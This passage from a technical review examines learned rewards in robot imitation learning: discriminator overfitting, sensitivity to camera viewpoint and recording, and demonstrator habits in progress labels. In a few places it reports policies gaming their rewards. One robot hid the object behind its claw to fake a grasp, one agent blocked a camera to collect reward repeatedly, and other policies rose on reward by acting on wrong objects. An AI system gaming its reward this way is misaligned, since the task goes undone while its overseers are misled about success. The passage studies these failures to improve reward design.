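|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, Sawyer | None added | Learns | About 155 |
| Lift a cube, Sawyer | Two extra blocks | Fails | About 180 |
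| Lift a cube | Demonstrator's body, plus extra blocks | Never begins to learn | Overtakes behavioural cloning, but slowly |
| Lift a cube | Colour of the object | Does worse than TRAIL | Solves the task |
| Stack cubes, Sawyer | None added | Fails | Succeeds |
| Insert a block, Jaco | Extra objects | Fails | Succeeds |

Adaptive stopping alone scored about 165 on the plain lifting task, slightly more than the full method. With two extra blocks in the scene, it scored about 30, while the full method scored 180 and outperformed the human operators. The constraint therefore accounts for most of the gain when the scene contains something to memorise, and adds nothing when it doesn't. The constraint also needs augmentation, without which the full method scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

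Nobody had added an irrelevant difference to the stacking task. Żołna and colleagues think TRAIL succeeded there because the method tolerates varied starting conditions. If they are right, ordinary variation between episodes is enough to mislead a discriminator with only 100 demonstrations to learn from.

They also tried giving the discriminator less detail to memorise, by using a small classifier on features from a vision network with random, untrained weights. It did reasonably well with the extra blocks, and with adaptive stopping it outperformed behavioural cloning, but it scored below TRAIL and still overfitted. Random features discard information without regard to the task, whereas TRAIL uses the constraining sets to determine what to discard.

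### Differences that the early frames do not contain

The designer of a constraining set has to know which frames carry no information about the task. Suppose the operator starts each demonstration with the gripper already around the cube, while the agent starts with the arm at rest. The gripper's position then distinguishes the operator's early frames from the agent's, and the constraint trains the discriminator to ignore it. As a result, the policy gets little reward for reaching the cube, which is the first thing it has to learn.

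Irrelevant differences may also appear only later in the episode. If a colleague walks through the background halfway through each demonstration, no early frame includes him, so the discriminator can use him to identify demonstrations. The same is true of a shadow that the demonstrator's arm casts only when raised. Random movement covers more of the episode but rarely lifts a cube, so it would probably miss the shadow too.

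Żołna and colleagues claim that a constraining set always helps, even if it captures only some of the irrelevant differences. Their experiments don't fully test this claim, because the extra blocks, the unfamiliar body and the changed colour were all visible from the first frame. If a difference that appears later separates the two sets just as well, the discriminator could switch to it, and the agent might gain nothing.

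The simulator also limits the evidence. The same software rendered both sets, so they differed only in the ways the researchers chose, without the changes in focus, exposure or wear that accumulate between sessions with a real camera. The experiment is therefore a clean test of the cause, but weak evidence of how well early frames would represent the differences in a laboratory.

### An independent test of uninformative data

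None of the later studies discussed below repeats the block experiment, but one separately tests the principle behind the constraining sets. In *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) recorded a simulated expert in one environment and trained an agent in another with different colours, a different robot body, or both. Their discriminator compresses each image into a short code, then classifies the codes of the four most recent images together.

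They limit how much the codes reveal about which environment an image came from. One bit is enough to tell two equally common environments apart with certainty. The limit is 0.99 bits on the demonstrations and the agent's attempts, and 0.001 bits on recordings of random behaviour from both environments.

The limit on the demonstrations is deliberately looser because a good demonstration gets further in the task than a beginner's attempt. A code that contained no information about the source therefore could not contain information about progress either. The limit can safely be close to zero only on data where progress is about equal in both environments. Żołna and colleagues apply their constraint only to frames without task behaviour for the same reason.

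Scores in the next table run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the expert. The environment's appearance changed in every task, and the robot's body also changed in all but the first two.

| Task | No limit | 0.99-bit limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Reach a target | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Hop forward | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Run on two legs | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
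| Push an object | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Strike an object | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Random-behaviour data improved the average on all six tasks, though the gain on the pole and running tasks was small compared with the variation between runs. The artifact's effect is clearest on the reaching task. Without any limit, the agent scored 0.99 when the two environments were identical and 0.20 when their appearance differed. With the limits, it still scored 0.97 when the environments were identical. All these figures come from five runs and use the best performance reached so far in each run, which overstates what the final policy would achieve.

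Cetin and Celiktutan also found that the discriminator could get around the limit. A separate network estimates how much the codes reveal, and when its estimates were temporarily inaccurate, information about the environment could pass through undetected. To counter this, they trained two such networks and used the higher estimate. TRAIL doesn't have this weakness because it measures the discriminator's accuracy directly.

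### Removing the difference from the input

Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid choosing uninformative frames by hand. Ovinnikov and Buhmann add a penalty meant to leave only features that predict the label in the same way under different conditions, which the user does not have to specify. *SeMAIL* (2023) trains one model for the parts of the scene that respond to the agent's actions and another for the rest, and the discriminator uses only the first. This works better for a moving background, which changes regardless of the robot's actions, than for an unfamiliar gripper, which moves with them. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) applies a similar separation to rewards learned from video.

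Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, change the images instead of the training objective. They replace each pair of consecutive frames with a map of changes in brightness. If I_t is the brightness of a pixel at time t and C is a threshold, the pixel becomes +1 when

log I_t − log I_{t−1} ≥ C,

Each pixel is set to +1 when the difference between the logarithms of its brightness in two frames is C or more, −1 when the difference is −C or less, and 0 otherwise. A lamp that doubles the brightness of both frames leaves this difference unchanged. The method was tested on simulated locomotion and a simulated robotic hand.

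This transformation would probably not solve the problem of the extra blocks. With a fixed camera, a map of changes would lose every stationary object, including the one the robot must pick up. Ramazzina and colleagues prevent this by shifting one of the two frames by a pixel, which preserves the outlines of stationary objects. But this would also preserve the outlines of the green and blue blocks, so a discriminator could still memorise their positions. The transformation would largely remove a difference in the gripper's colour, but not a difference in its shape.

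Some differences between bodies affect movement as well as appearance. A demonstrator with a longer arm may make movements that the robot can't reproduce, and the discriminator can recognise the demonstrator by those movements in the middle of an episode. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) estimates from the robot's experience which demonstrated movements are feasible, and weights the discriminator's training accordingly. According to Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, this work also tested simulation-trained policies on a real robot.

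Irrelevant objects can also mislead a frozen reward model. *CriticHack* trained policies against learned visual rewards and found that attempts on the wrong object became more common as task success rose. The reward model still separated successes from failures overall, so checking its accuracy did not reveal the problem. The remedy was to re-render each attempt with the irrelevant objects in their initial positions and score the new images. For example, a drawer the robot opened by mistake appears closed in the new images, so opening it earns no credit. This stopped wrong-object attempts from becoming more common in two simulated tasks and on a physical robot. Unlike using early frames, re-rendering covers objects that move late in an episode, but it requires a way to re-render the scene and a list of irrelevant objects.

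### When the actions or joint readings identify the agent

Even without camera images, a discriminator can tell the expert's data from the agent's by an irrelevant difference. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a board game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to hit a ball. The discriminator received positions, velocities and actions as numbers. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but the agent could use up to 1.0. Its commands were exactly at that limit on 99.65% of steps, and it played poorly.

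The discriminator had learned something useful about the game, because its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, but the score dropped only from 0.52 to 0.50 over the whole range of distances. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have separated expert from agent by the size of the commands alone, though they caution that their experiment can't establish this. Its accuracy of 55 to 60% fits the explanation poorly, because a rule that assigned every command above 0.2 to the agent would have been right almost every time. However, they paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the agent's data exceeded 75%, which may have kept it from learning the rule. Giving the agent the expert's speed limit would test this explanation directly.

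Zhu and Wang found a clearer case of near-perfect separation. They trained a large vision-language robot policy to imitate a stronger one on a simulated pick-and-place task. When the discriminator received robot states and actions, its accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps. The policy's success rate went from 26.2% before training to 25.4% after. Weaker discriminator training lowered the discriminator's accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8, but the policy's success rate stayed at about 26%.

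The discriminator was probably not the only cause. Zhu and Wang later removed the actions from its input, leaving only the robot's eight joint positions. Success was still 26.2% until they raised the policy's learning rate, after which it reached 68.8%, and longer training on each batch brought it to 76.6%. At the original learning rate, success reached only 28.1% even when the stronger policy scored every action directly, without a discriminator. Several settings changed between these runs, so they don't isolate the effect of any one setting. But they do show that discriminator accuracy near 100% is weak evidence about why a policy failed to learn, unless someone has also checked that the policy can learn from a good reward with the same settings.

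## How much do camera viewpoint and recording quality change a learned reward?

A learned reward can change with the camera's viewpoint or recording quality even when the scene stays the same. Researchers measure this by filming or rendering one execution of a task in two ways and scoring both recordings with the same model. The robot does the same thing in both, so any difference in score comes from the recording. These tests measure how sensitive the reward is to the recording, but only a training run can show whether a policy would learn to exploit the difference in score.

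### One execution, two recordings

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* introduces the reward model DiTaR and compares it with three older ones. VIPER gives high rewards to videos that a video-prediction model rates as likely. Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video-generating model, and ReWiND estimates progress from a video and an instruction. All four learn what to reward from recordings, though none is strictly a success classifier.

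The researchers altered expert videos from simulated tasks and a real robot. The table shows how much the reward changed, in percent, compared with the unaltered video.

| Change to the recording | Videos | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted | Simulated | 44.6 | 42.8 | 59.5 | 24.3 |
| Camera shifted | Real | 10.2 | 32.3 | 60.8 | 4.2 |
| Camera turned by 8° | Simulated | 40.9 | 44.7 | 55.0 | 28.3 |
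| Camera turned by 8° | Real | 16.1 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 4.3 |
| Heavy lighting change | Simulated | 49.7 | 39.3 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| Heavy lighting change | Real | 29.5 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 1.6 |

Knocking a tripod could easily turn a camera by 8°. DiTaR's reward changed the least in every row, but it still changed by 19 to 28% on simulated videos. Real robot videos made up 95% of its training data, which may be why its reward changed so much less on them.

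On a second set of simulated tasks, the researchers turned the camera by 4° to 32°. The relative change in ReWiND's reward was 3.8 to 10.7 times that in DiTaR's, with the largest ratio at 24°. When they rendered the same executions from a second simulated camera, ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5% and DiTaR's by 3.2%.

A 1.25-times zoom on one video of a robot pressing a button changed the average reward by 314.1% for VIPER, 42.2% for ReWiND, 33.5% for Diffusion Reward and 1.4% for DiTaR. VIPER's reward fell over much of the episode, while Diffusion Reward's rose. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

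Percentages are also an imperfect way to compare models because they depend on where each reward scale has its zero. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is 100%, but if every reward were 10 points higher, the same rise would be about 1%. A constant shift in reward is harmless when episodes have a fixed length. In the zoom example, ReWiND's reward was too low but still rose as the robot progressed, so a policy could probably have learned from it. The shift would do more harm if it varied during the episode or if software compared the reward with a fixed threshold.

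DiTaR had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on several large robot datasets with different cameras, while the other three models trained only on expert videos of the tasks in question. Some of its stability may come from its more varied training data and not from its design.

Reward models built on CLIP are also sensitive to viewpoint. Their reward is often the similarity between CLIP's numerical codes for an image and for the instruction. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the image codes for five simulated tasks, each seen from three viewpoints, and found that they clustered by viewpoint rather than by task. Switching cameras every five steps during a successful execution made the reward fluctuate drastically.

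### A general reward model before and after adaptation

In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Robometer with many more cameras, comparing its progress estimates with the true progress recorded by a simulator. They then fine-tuned it separately for each of four tasks and tested it from camera directions inside and outside the fine-tuning range. The table gives the average error on a progress scale from 0 to 1, using one camera at a time.

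| Task | Model | Directions seen in fine-tuning | Edge directions | Far directions | Narrower field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | Original | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| Pick up a cube | Fine-tuned | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| Push a cube | Original | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| Push a cube | Fine-tuned | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| Stack cubes | Original | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.302 |
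| Stack cubes | Fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| Insert a peg | Original | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.168 |
| Insert a peg | Fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.052 |

The original model's error was large for every group of cameras and differed little between groups. Fine-tuning reduced the error for every group, but on two tasks it also made the error depend on the camera. The fine-tuned model's error was 2.2 times as large from far directions as from familiar ones in cube pushing, and 1.9 times as large in peg insertion. Testing the fine-tuned model only from its usual camera positions would not reveal this difference.

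Each figure comes from a single training run. An average can also hide disagreement about individual states, so Tu and colleagues measured how much the fine-tuned model's estimates for the same state varied between cameras in the cube-picking task. The standard deviation was between 0.041 and 0.057, roughly half the average error.

### Lighting, frame timing and compression

Of these tests, the heavy lighting change is most like a change in exposure. It changed every model's reward, though by only 1.6% for DiTaR on real videos. A different exposure setting can also blur motion and wash out bright areas, which these tests didn't measure.

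The tests of frame timing suggest how a faulty camera or a different frame rate might affect a learned reward. The DiTaR researchers repeated frames in 16 real expert videos, which lowered DiTaR's reward by 26.4% but raised VIPER's by 5.3% and Diffusion Reward's by 6.8%. In simulated videos, moving frames by up to two positions lowered DiTaR's reward by 19.1% and VIPER's by 4.7%, and changed the other two by no more than 1.5%.

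The researchers count DiTaR's lower scores as a strength because a repeated frame shows no new progress. But a camera that drops frames can produce the same video if its software fills the gaps by repeating the last image. The robot would then lose reward because of a recording fault. A model that responds to the order and pace of events is likely to respond to some recording faults too.

Frame rate could also become a spurious feature. If the engineer films her successes at 30 frames per second and her failures at 10, a classifier that receives short sequences of frames can separate them by how far the arm moves between images. DiTaR's training partly compensates for such differences by skipping more frames in some datasets than in others, so that clips cover similar lengths of time.

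None of these experiments varies compression, sensor noise or motion-capture noise, but the density-ratio argument applies to all three. For example, if a demonstrator's captured joint positions jitter and the simulated agent's don't, a discriminator can use the jitter to identify the demonstrator. The argument doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

### Do policies exploit the camera?

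*CriticHack* gives a rule for predicting which errors a policy will exploit. When training limits how far the policy can change from its starting point, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. The rule correctly predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead a policy to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not become more common in the other two.

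If a fixed camera adds the same error to every attempt, the rule predicts that the policy won't exploit it, because the error gives no attempt an advantage over another. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the policy can choose movements that lead to a favourable view. It can also do this with a fixed camera if the arm can block the view.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The learning system inferred its reward from their judgements. Because people saw the scene from only one side, the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

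The policy exploited the camera view, but the error began with the human judges, who labelled false grasps as real. Even a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would have rewarded the trick. *MONA* (2025) shows another way to exploit a camera in a small grid world where an agent must push a block into a hole. An episode ends when a camera detects a block entering the hole, but the agent can push one block in front of the camera and then collect the reward more than once. That reward was written by hand rather than learned.

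Neither case shows a policy moving to a viewpoint because a reward model had learned to associate it with success. The tests of DiTaR and Robometer, which score recorded attempts, don't show this either. Nor does any of this evidence show a policy exploiting lighting, frame rate or other aspects of recording quality. The measured sensitivity is still a reason to expect such exploitation when the policy controls the recording.

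### A biased view and a blocked view

A turned camera and a blocked camera cause different problems. After an 8° turn, the memory card is still visible, and a better model could score it correctly. If the gripper completely hides the slot, the image x is equally likely whether the card is in or not:

p(x | success) / p(x | failure) = 1.

A classifier can't tell from an image whether the task succeeded if the camera didn't record the necessary evidence. Training on random crops, colour changes or synthetic views may reduce the effect of a turned camera, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

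Requiring the model to ignore viewpoint can even make the learned reward worse. If the model's internal features must be identical for a clear view and a blocked one, they can contain only what both views show. The model then has to discard the position of the card, which the blocked view hides.

In manipulation tasks, the camera's view is often partly blocked. Tu and colleagues note that a cube on top of another can look much like a cube behind it to a single camera. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Robo-Dopamine* that small but important steps may be visible only from the robot's wrist. They trained their progress model on more than 3,400 hours of video, using synchronised views from several cameras. People had to mark the key moments in the expert recordings.

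A second camera helps only if the system combines the views sensibly. Suppose a successful insertion gets a success probability of 0.99 from a camera with a clear view and 0.5 from a blocked camera. The average is 0.745, which is below the 0.85 threshold used in *PAKT*, so the robot gets no reward. Averaging caused a similar problem for Robometer on the cube-picking task. Scores from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788, but averaging them with scores from the worst camera reduced this to 0.434. Using all five cameras gave 0.501.

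### Removing the viewpoint from the features

In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) made an early attempt to remove viewpoint information. They wanted an agent to learn from demonstrations filmed at a different angle from its own camera. An ordinary GAIL discriminator would quickly learn to tell the two cameras apart, so they divided it into three networks. The first turns each image into features, the second uses those features to predict whether an expert was acting, and the third uses them to predict which environment the image came from.

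If L_expert and L_source are the losses of the two predictions, the feature network trains to lower

L_expert − λ L_source.

The network that predicts the source still trains to lower L_source. Each network adjusts its weights using a gradient, which gives the direction that would reduce the loss. The method, called gradient reversal, flips the sign of the source network's gradient before it reaches the feature network, so the features change to make the source harder to predict. This resembles TRAIL's reversed loss, but TRAIL applies its reversal only to frames that contain no task behaviour.

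The method also needs recordings of failures from the demonstrator's camera. Without them, every expert image would come from one camera and every non-expert image from the other, so removing all information about the camera would also remove all information about expertise. Even with the failures, no expert image comes from the agent's camera, so an unrestricted discriminator could still reject everything the agent does by recognizing the camera. The reversed gradient is meant to prevent this.

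Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simple simulated tasks. In two of them, moving a point to a target and reaching with a two-jointed arm, the cameras were about 40° apart. The third changed only the colour of a pendulum. The agents learned reasonable policies for all three tasks, but they did worse than agents trained on demonstrations from their own viewpoint. Gradient reversal was essential for good performance on each task. On the point task, the final reward still varied roughly linearly with the angle between the cameras, so the method reduced the effect of viewpoint but did not eliminate it.

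It can also remove information the task requires, and when λ was too high, the features no longer contained enough to learn an accurate reward. Learning failed altogether on the pendulum task when the researchers changed the camera angle instead of the colour. They attribute this to the lack of a target in the scene, which left too little information once viewpoint information was removed.

*Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a separate discriminator for each camera perspective, so one set of features doesn't have to fit every view. The learner chooses which perspective to use for each attempt, and the discriminator compares the learner with the expert from that perspective. This removes the difference in viewpoint but requires demonstrations from every perspective.

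Zhou and colleagues use three networks to separate the scene in an image from the viewpoint. One network encodes the scene and another encodes the viewpoint. The third reconstructs an image from the scene code of one picture and the view code of another. Given a pressed button filmed from the left and an open drawer filmed from the right, it should produce the pressed button seen from the right. The reward uses only the scene code.

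After this training, the codes clustered by task, and the reward stayed consistent when the camera switched every five steps. Policies trained with the repaired reward reached high success rates under each of three cameras on two tasks. The policies received the simulator's state instead of images, so the camera could affect them only through the reward. This is evidence that the repaired reward works from different viewpoints, but the three-camera test didn't compare it with the original reward.

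The extra training took about two hours and used only 500 images, but it requires pictures of the same scene from several positions. A simulator can render these automatically, whereas a laboratory would need several synchronised cameras or a scene that stays still while someone moves a single camera.

### Supplying the camera position and combining views

Tu and colleagues take the opposite approach and give Robometer the camera's position. Each small patch of an image corresponds to a line running from the camera into the room. If c is the camera's position and d is the direction of that line, the model receives the six numbers

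r = (d, c × d),

where × is the cross product. The direction alone would be the same for parallel lines from two different cameras, and the second part distinguishes them. The model can then interpret movement across the image differently depending on where the camera stands.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, using camera geometry with one camera reduced the error on the cube-picking task by 27.0% for familiar directions, 14.8% for directions at the edge of the training range, and 13.9% for directions beyond it. Camera geometry therefore gave no special advantage for unfamiliar directions.

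For two cameras, the researchers also changed how the model combines images. Robometer processes its input in order, and each part can use only what came before it. If frames from cameras A and B alternate, B's frame can use A's frame from the same moment, but A's can't use B's. The modified model lets both frames use each other while still hiding later moments. It also stops each frame from using its own progress estimate, so any estimate it uses from that moment comes from the other camera.

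This joint model reduced the error by 41 to 69% compared with averaging the fine-tuned model's two estimates. One of its cameras always stayed in the same place, so these results don't cover cases where both move to unfamiliar positions. Most of the gain over a simpler joint model came from the change in attention. Adding camera positions to the new attention scheme lowered the error from 0.0371 to 0.0335 for far directions on the cube-picking task.

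On three real tasks, the average error fell from 0.103 to 0.081. The progress labels for those recordings came from elapsed time, and the demonstrations contained no failures, so the result gives little evidence of whether the model would detect a failed insertion. Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on the model's scores.

The method requires calibrated cameras and a separately adapted model for each task, and its sensitivity to calibration errors is unknown. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) applies a similar idea to robot policies instead of rewards. Supplying the camera's position improved every policy on three real tasks. The researchers estimated each camera's position using printed markers called AprilTags. If the tripod moved, an engineer would have to measure the camera's position again or track it continuously.

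### Separating task changes from other changes

DiTaR starts with a pretrained network that compresses short video clips, then learns to divide their contents in two stages. It doesn't require camera positions or viewpoint labels.

1. A first encoder receives a clip and the written instruction. A decoder uses its output, the instruction and the beginning of the clip to reconstruct what comes later. Since the instruction already describes the task, the encoder's small output should mostly contain everything else.
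2. The researchers freeze both networks and remove the instruction from the decoder's input. A second encoder must now extract from the video whatever the instruction used to supply. Its output serves as the task code.

Another model learns to predict the task code from the preceding frames and the instruction. If e_t is its prediction error at step t, the reward is

exp(−e_t) − exp(−e_{t−4}).

The robot gains reward when its behaviour fits the learned pattern better than it did four steps earlier. If a different camera lowers the fit at both steps by the same amount, the reward doesn't change.

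The researchers compared this design with a version that used a single encoder trained without instructions. Across 12 simulated tasks, policies trained with the full design succeeded 94.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the simpler one. On three real tasks, policies succeeded in 83.3% of trials when trained with DiTaR's rewards and 43.3% when trained with ReWiND's. These experiments show that the task code helps with learning, but the camera stayed the same, so they don't show whether the code is why DiTaR tolerates different viewpoints.

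The separation may also be incomplete. An instruction such as "open the drawer" doesn't specify how far the drawer has moved at each moment, so the first encoder may store some of that information even though computing the reward requires it. The training objective doesn't guarantee that the task code will contain every relevant detail.

Training the encoders and the prediction model took about 240 GPU-hours. In the online experiments, the policies received the simulator's success signal and an exploration bonus in addition to DiTaR's video reward, which provided guidance between successes. The researchers leave learning from the video reward alone to future work.

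## Do demonstrators' habits and mistakes become part of the reward?

Cameras record a demonstrator's habits along with the task, so better cameras don't remove them. Some habits are only style, unnecessary but harmless, such as always bringing the memory card in from the left. Others are suboptimal actions that make the result worse, such as hitting the rim of the slot before finding it. Whether a habit is style or suboptimal can depend on the goal. A slow approach is style if only a seated card matters, but suboptimal if the robot has to insert 500 cards an hour.

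A discriminator has no way to separate the two, because the density ratio it learns contains no information about harm.

### Copying a habit at the demonstrator's rate

Suppose the operator hesitates before grasping the card in 20% of the demonstrations. If each attempt counts as one recording and the discriminator is ideal, GAIL's reward for hesitating depends on how often the policy already hesitates.

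| Share of the policy's attempts with a hesitation | Reward for hesitating | Reward for not hesitating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.85 |

A policy that hesitates in fewer than 20% of attempts earns more reward by hesitating, and one that hesitates more often earns more by not hesitating. The two rewards are equal only at 20%, which is how often a policy that matches the demonstrations hesitates. The same holds for outright failures, so if the operator drops one card in ten, a policy that exactly matches the demonstrations does too.

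The operator may have hesitated because, for example, depth is hard to judge on a screen. A robot with a depth sensor doesn't have this problem, but it gets the same reward for waiting.

A frozen success classifier behaves differently because its negative examples are labelled failures. If operators hesitated in 20% of their successes and 50% of their failures, observing a hesitation multiplies the odds of success by 0.4. The classifier then penalises hesitating, whether or not it caused any of the failures.

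Tests with artificial demonstrators can miss such problems, because a trained agent doesn't get tired or lose sight of the slot. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared artificial and human demonstrations and concluded that the artificial ones are a poor substitute. This supports testing on human data, but the comparison didn't isolate particular habits, so it doesn't show which human traits cause the problems.

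### A pause that counts as progress

Progress models trained on elapsed time can inherit a delay directly from their labels, which equal t/T for frame t of a demonstration T frames long. If the operator in a 100-frame demonstration stops at frame 40 and moves again at frame 70, the label rises from 0.40 to 0.70 during the pause, although nothing in the scene changes. The pause also reduces the amount each of the 70 working frames adds to the label, from 0.014 to 0.010.

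What the model learns from these labels depends on its input. If it receives one image at a time, its best estimate for all 30 identical images is their average label, about 0.55, so a robot that stands still gains nothing by waiting longer. A model that receives a sequence of frames can use the length of the pause to predict the rising label, which is worse because it can then reward the robot for waiting.

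Suppose the reward for each step is the rise in estimated progress. With the second model, a robot that waits for 30 frames can earn 0.30, the same as for 30 frames of work. It can earn this without finishing the task, but not on top of the full reward for finishing, because the rises add up to the last estimate minus the first. In the extreme case, where the estimate depends only on elapsed time, a robot that never touches the card gets the same total as one that inserts it.

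Labels in seconds have a similar fault. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained a model to estimate the time left until a task is complete. If t_G is the moment of completion, the label is

max(0, t_G − t).

If the operator pauses for three seconds, this label falls by three seconds during the pause. The pause also adds three seconds to the label of every earlier frame, which makes those states appear further from the goal. *RynnValue* acknowledges that its labels assume demonstrators work in roughly the shortest possible time. *VPFlow* (2026), which plans robot movements using a similar measure, notes that values learned from unhurried play reflect the demonstrators' behavior rather than the shortest route.

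Averaging over several demonstrators reduces the effect of one slow operator but doesn't remove it. Suppose three recordings take 5 seconds to finish from the same state and a fourth takes 15. The average is 7.5 seconds, longer than three of the four took. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, addresses a similar problem by giving more weight to better outcomes. If outcomes better than the estimate count nine times as much as worse ones, the estimate in this example becomes 5.4 seconds. This doesn't help if all four operators paused at the same point, because the recordings then contain no faster outcome to favour.

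Hand-marked labels depend very little on elapsed time. To compare several value models, *VICTR* (2026) divided each task into n milestones and assigned the value k/n when the robot reached milestone k, so a long pause between milestones adds nothing to the value. It spread each rise over 2.5 seconds to avoid a sudden jump. Someone still has to choose the milestones and mark them in every video, which would be expensive for the 7,000 hours of recordings used for *RynnValue*.

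### Breaking the link between time and order

Huang and colleagues kept the time labels but made it harder for the model to infer them from the order of the frames. They selected eight frames at irregular intervals from each clip. They put the frames in random order in half the training sequences and mostly in forward order, with occasional steps back, in the rest. They also prevented the model from extrapolating its estimate for one frame from its estimates for others.

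The test set contained 976 attempts from six robot datasets that the model had not trained on. People had graded each attempt as failed, suboptimal or successful. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a model ranks every pair of attempts correctly and −1 if it reverses every pair.

| Training method | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.704 |
| Without shuffled frames | 0.159 |
| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
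| Without isolated estimates | 0.611 |

With ties excluded, a score of 0.704 means the model ranked about 85% of pairs correctly, while 0.159 means about 58%. A model that can use a frame's position in the sequence evidently relies on it heavily, and then has trouble telling good attempts from bad ones.

Shuffling doesn't correct the labels. It probably makes pauses less harmful because the model can no longer count the frames in a pause, so its estimate is close to the average in the earlier example. But if demonstrators usually dawdled after reaching a state, that state still has a long time-to-completion. The ranking test scores whole attempts, so it doesn't show how the model handles a pause within one. In a plotted example from a real robot, the model's estimate worsened sharply when the robot moved away from a productive state, while Robometer's stayed nearly flat.

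How a system uses the estimate also affects the damage. If v_t is the estimated number of seconds left, Huang and colleagues added

0.1 × (v_t − γ v_{t+1})

to a reward of −1 for every step before success and 0 for the successful final step. With γ close to 1, a false countdown of one second earns about 0.1, while an extra step costs 1. Waiting would pay only if a single step lasted about ten seconds. Human operators also decided which attempts had succeeded, so the model couldn't end an episode by mistake. Under these conditions, policies trained online on four real tasks succeeded in 72.5% of trials, compared with 52.5% when Robometer supplied the estimates and 48.8% with no estimates at all. The result shows that imperfect time labels can still support learning, at least when a step penalty and a human judge limit the effect of their errors.

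The same model was less reliable as a filter for demonstrations. Removing the segments it rated as poor raised the average success rate of imitation learning on the four tasks from 35.0% to 42.5%. Success at placing bread in a basket rose from 30% to 70%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. The researchers suspect that the filter discarded useful segments because the camera images didn't show how firmly the robot held the box or how well it lined up with the drawer. The filter may be especially likely to discard slow, careful alignment, which can look like hesitation from a distance.

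In World Value Models, Liang and colleagues start with the usual t/T labels, then keep, repeat or reverse the frames in short chunks, changing the labels as well as the order of the frames. Repeated frames show the model time passing without progress, and reversed chunks show it progress being lost. The team also built a test set of 800 imperfect attempts in which people had labelled progress frame by frame, so a model can't do well on it just by tracking elapsed time. Artificial pauses may still be easier to recognise than real ones, because a repeated image is perfectly still, whereas an operator who hesitates usually moves the gripper slightly. The original t/T label also keeps rising during a real hesitation.

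### What is a retry worth?

A retry is harder to label than a pause because it contains both a mistake and its correction. Suppose the card catches on the rim and the operator pulls back to line it up again. Liang and colleagues point out that a measure of visual distance to the goal can count this as lost progress, even though it helps. A time label gives credit for the retreat, but it would also give credit for pulling back for no reason.

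Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, asked annotators to mark only the moment when a correction begins. Their method, ReTVL, assumes that the value of the state falls as the mistake develops, reaches its lowest point near that moment and rises as the correction takes effect. Outside these periods, successful demonstrations keep the label t/T. Near a retry, the model learns from pairs of moments. If V₊ is its estimate for the moment that should score higher and V₋ its estimate for the other, training lowers

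−w log σ((V₊ − V₋)/τ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a probability, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The weight w is smaller for pairs that reach further from the marked moment, where the assumed order is less certain to hold.

The researchers trained ReTVL on 30 annotated recordings for each of four real tasks and tested it on 20 others. They compared it with Robometer; TOPReward, which uses a vision-language model's probability that the task is complete; and RECAP-Value, which learns from the number of steps left before success. The first column below measures how closely a model's estimates follow the order of frames in clean successes. The other two show how often the model rated the state before the mistake, or the state after recovery, higher than the state at the retry.

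| Model | Agreement with frame order | Before mistake preferred | After recovery preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer's scores followed the order of frames almost perfectly, but it scored the state before the mistake higher in fewer than one comparison in ten. A model whose score simply rises with time would produce the same pattern. High agreement with frame order is therefore poor evidence that a reward model will detect an error.

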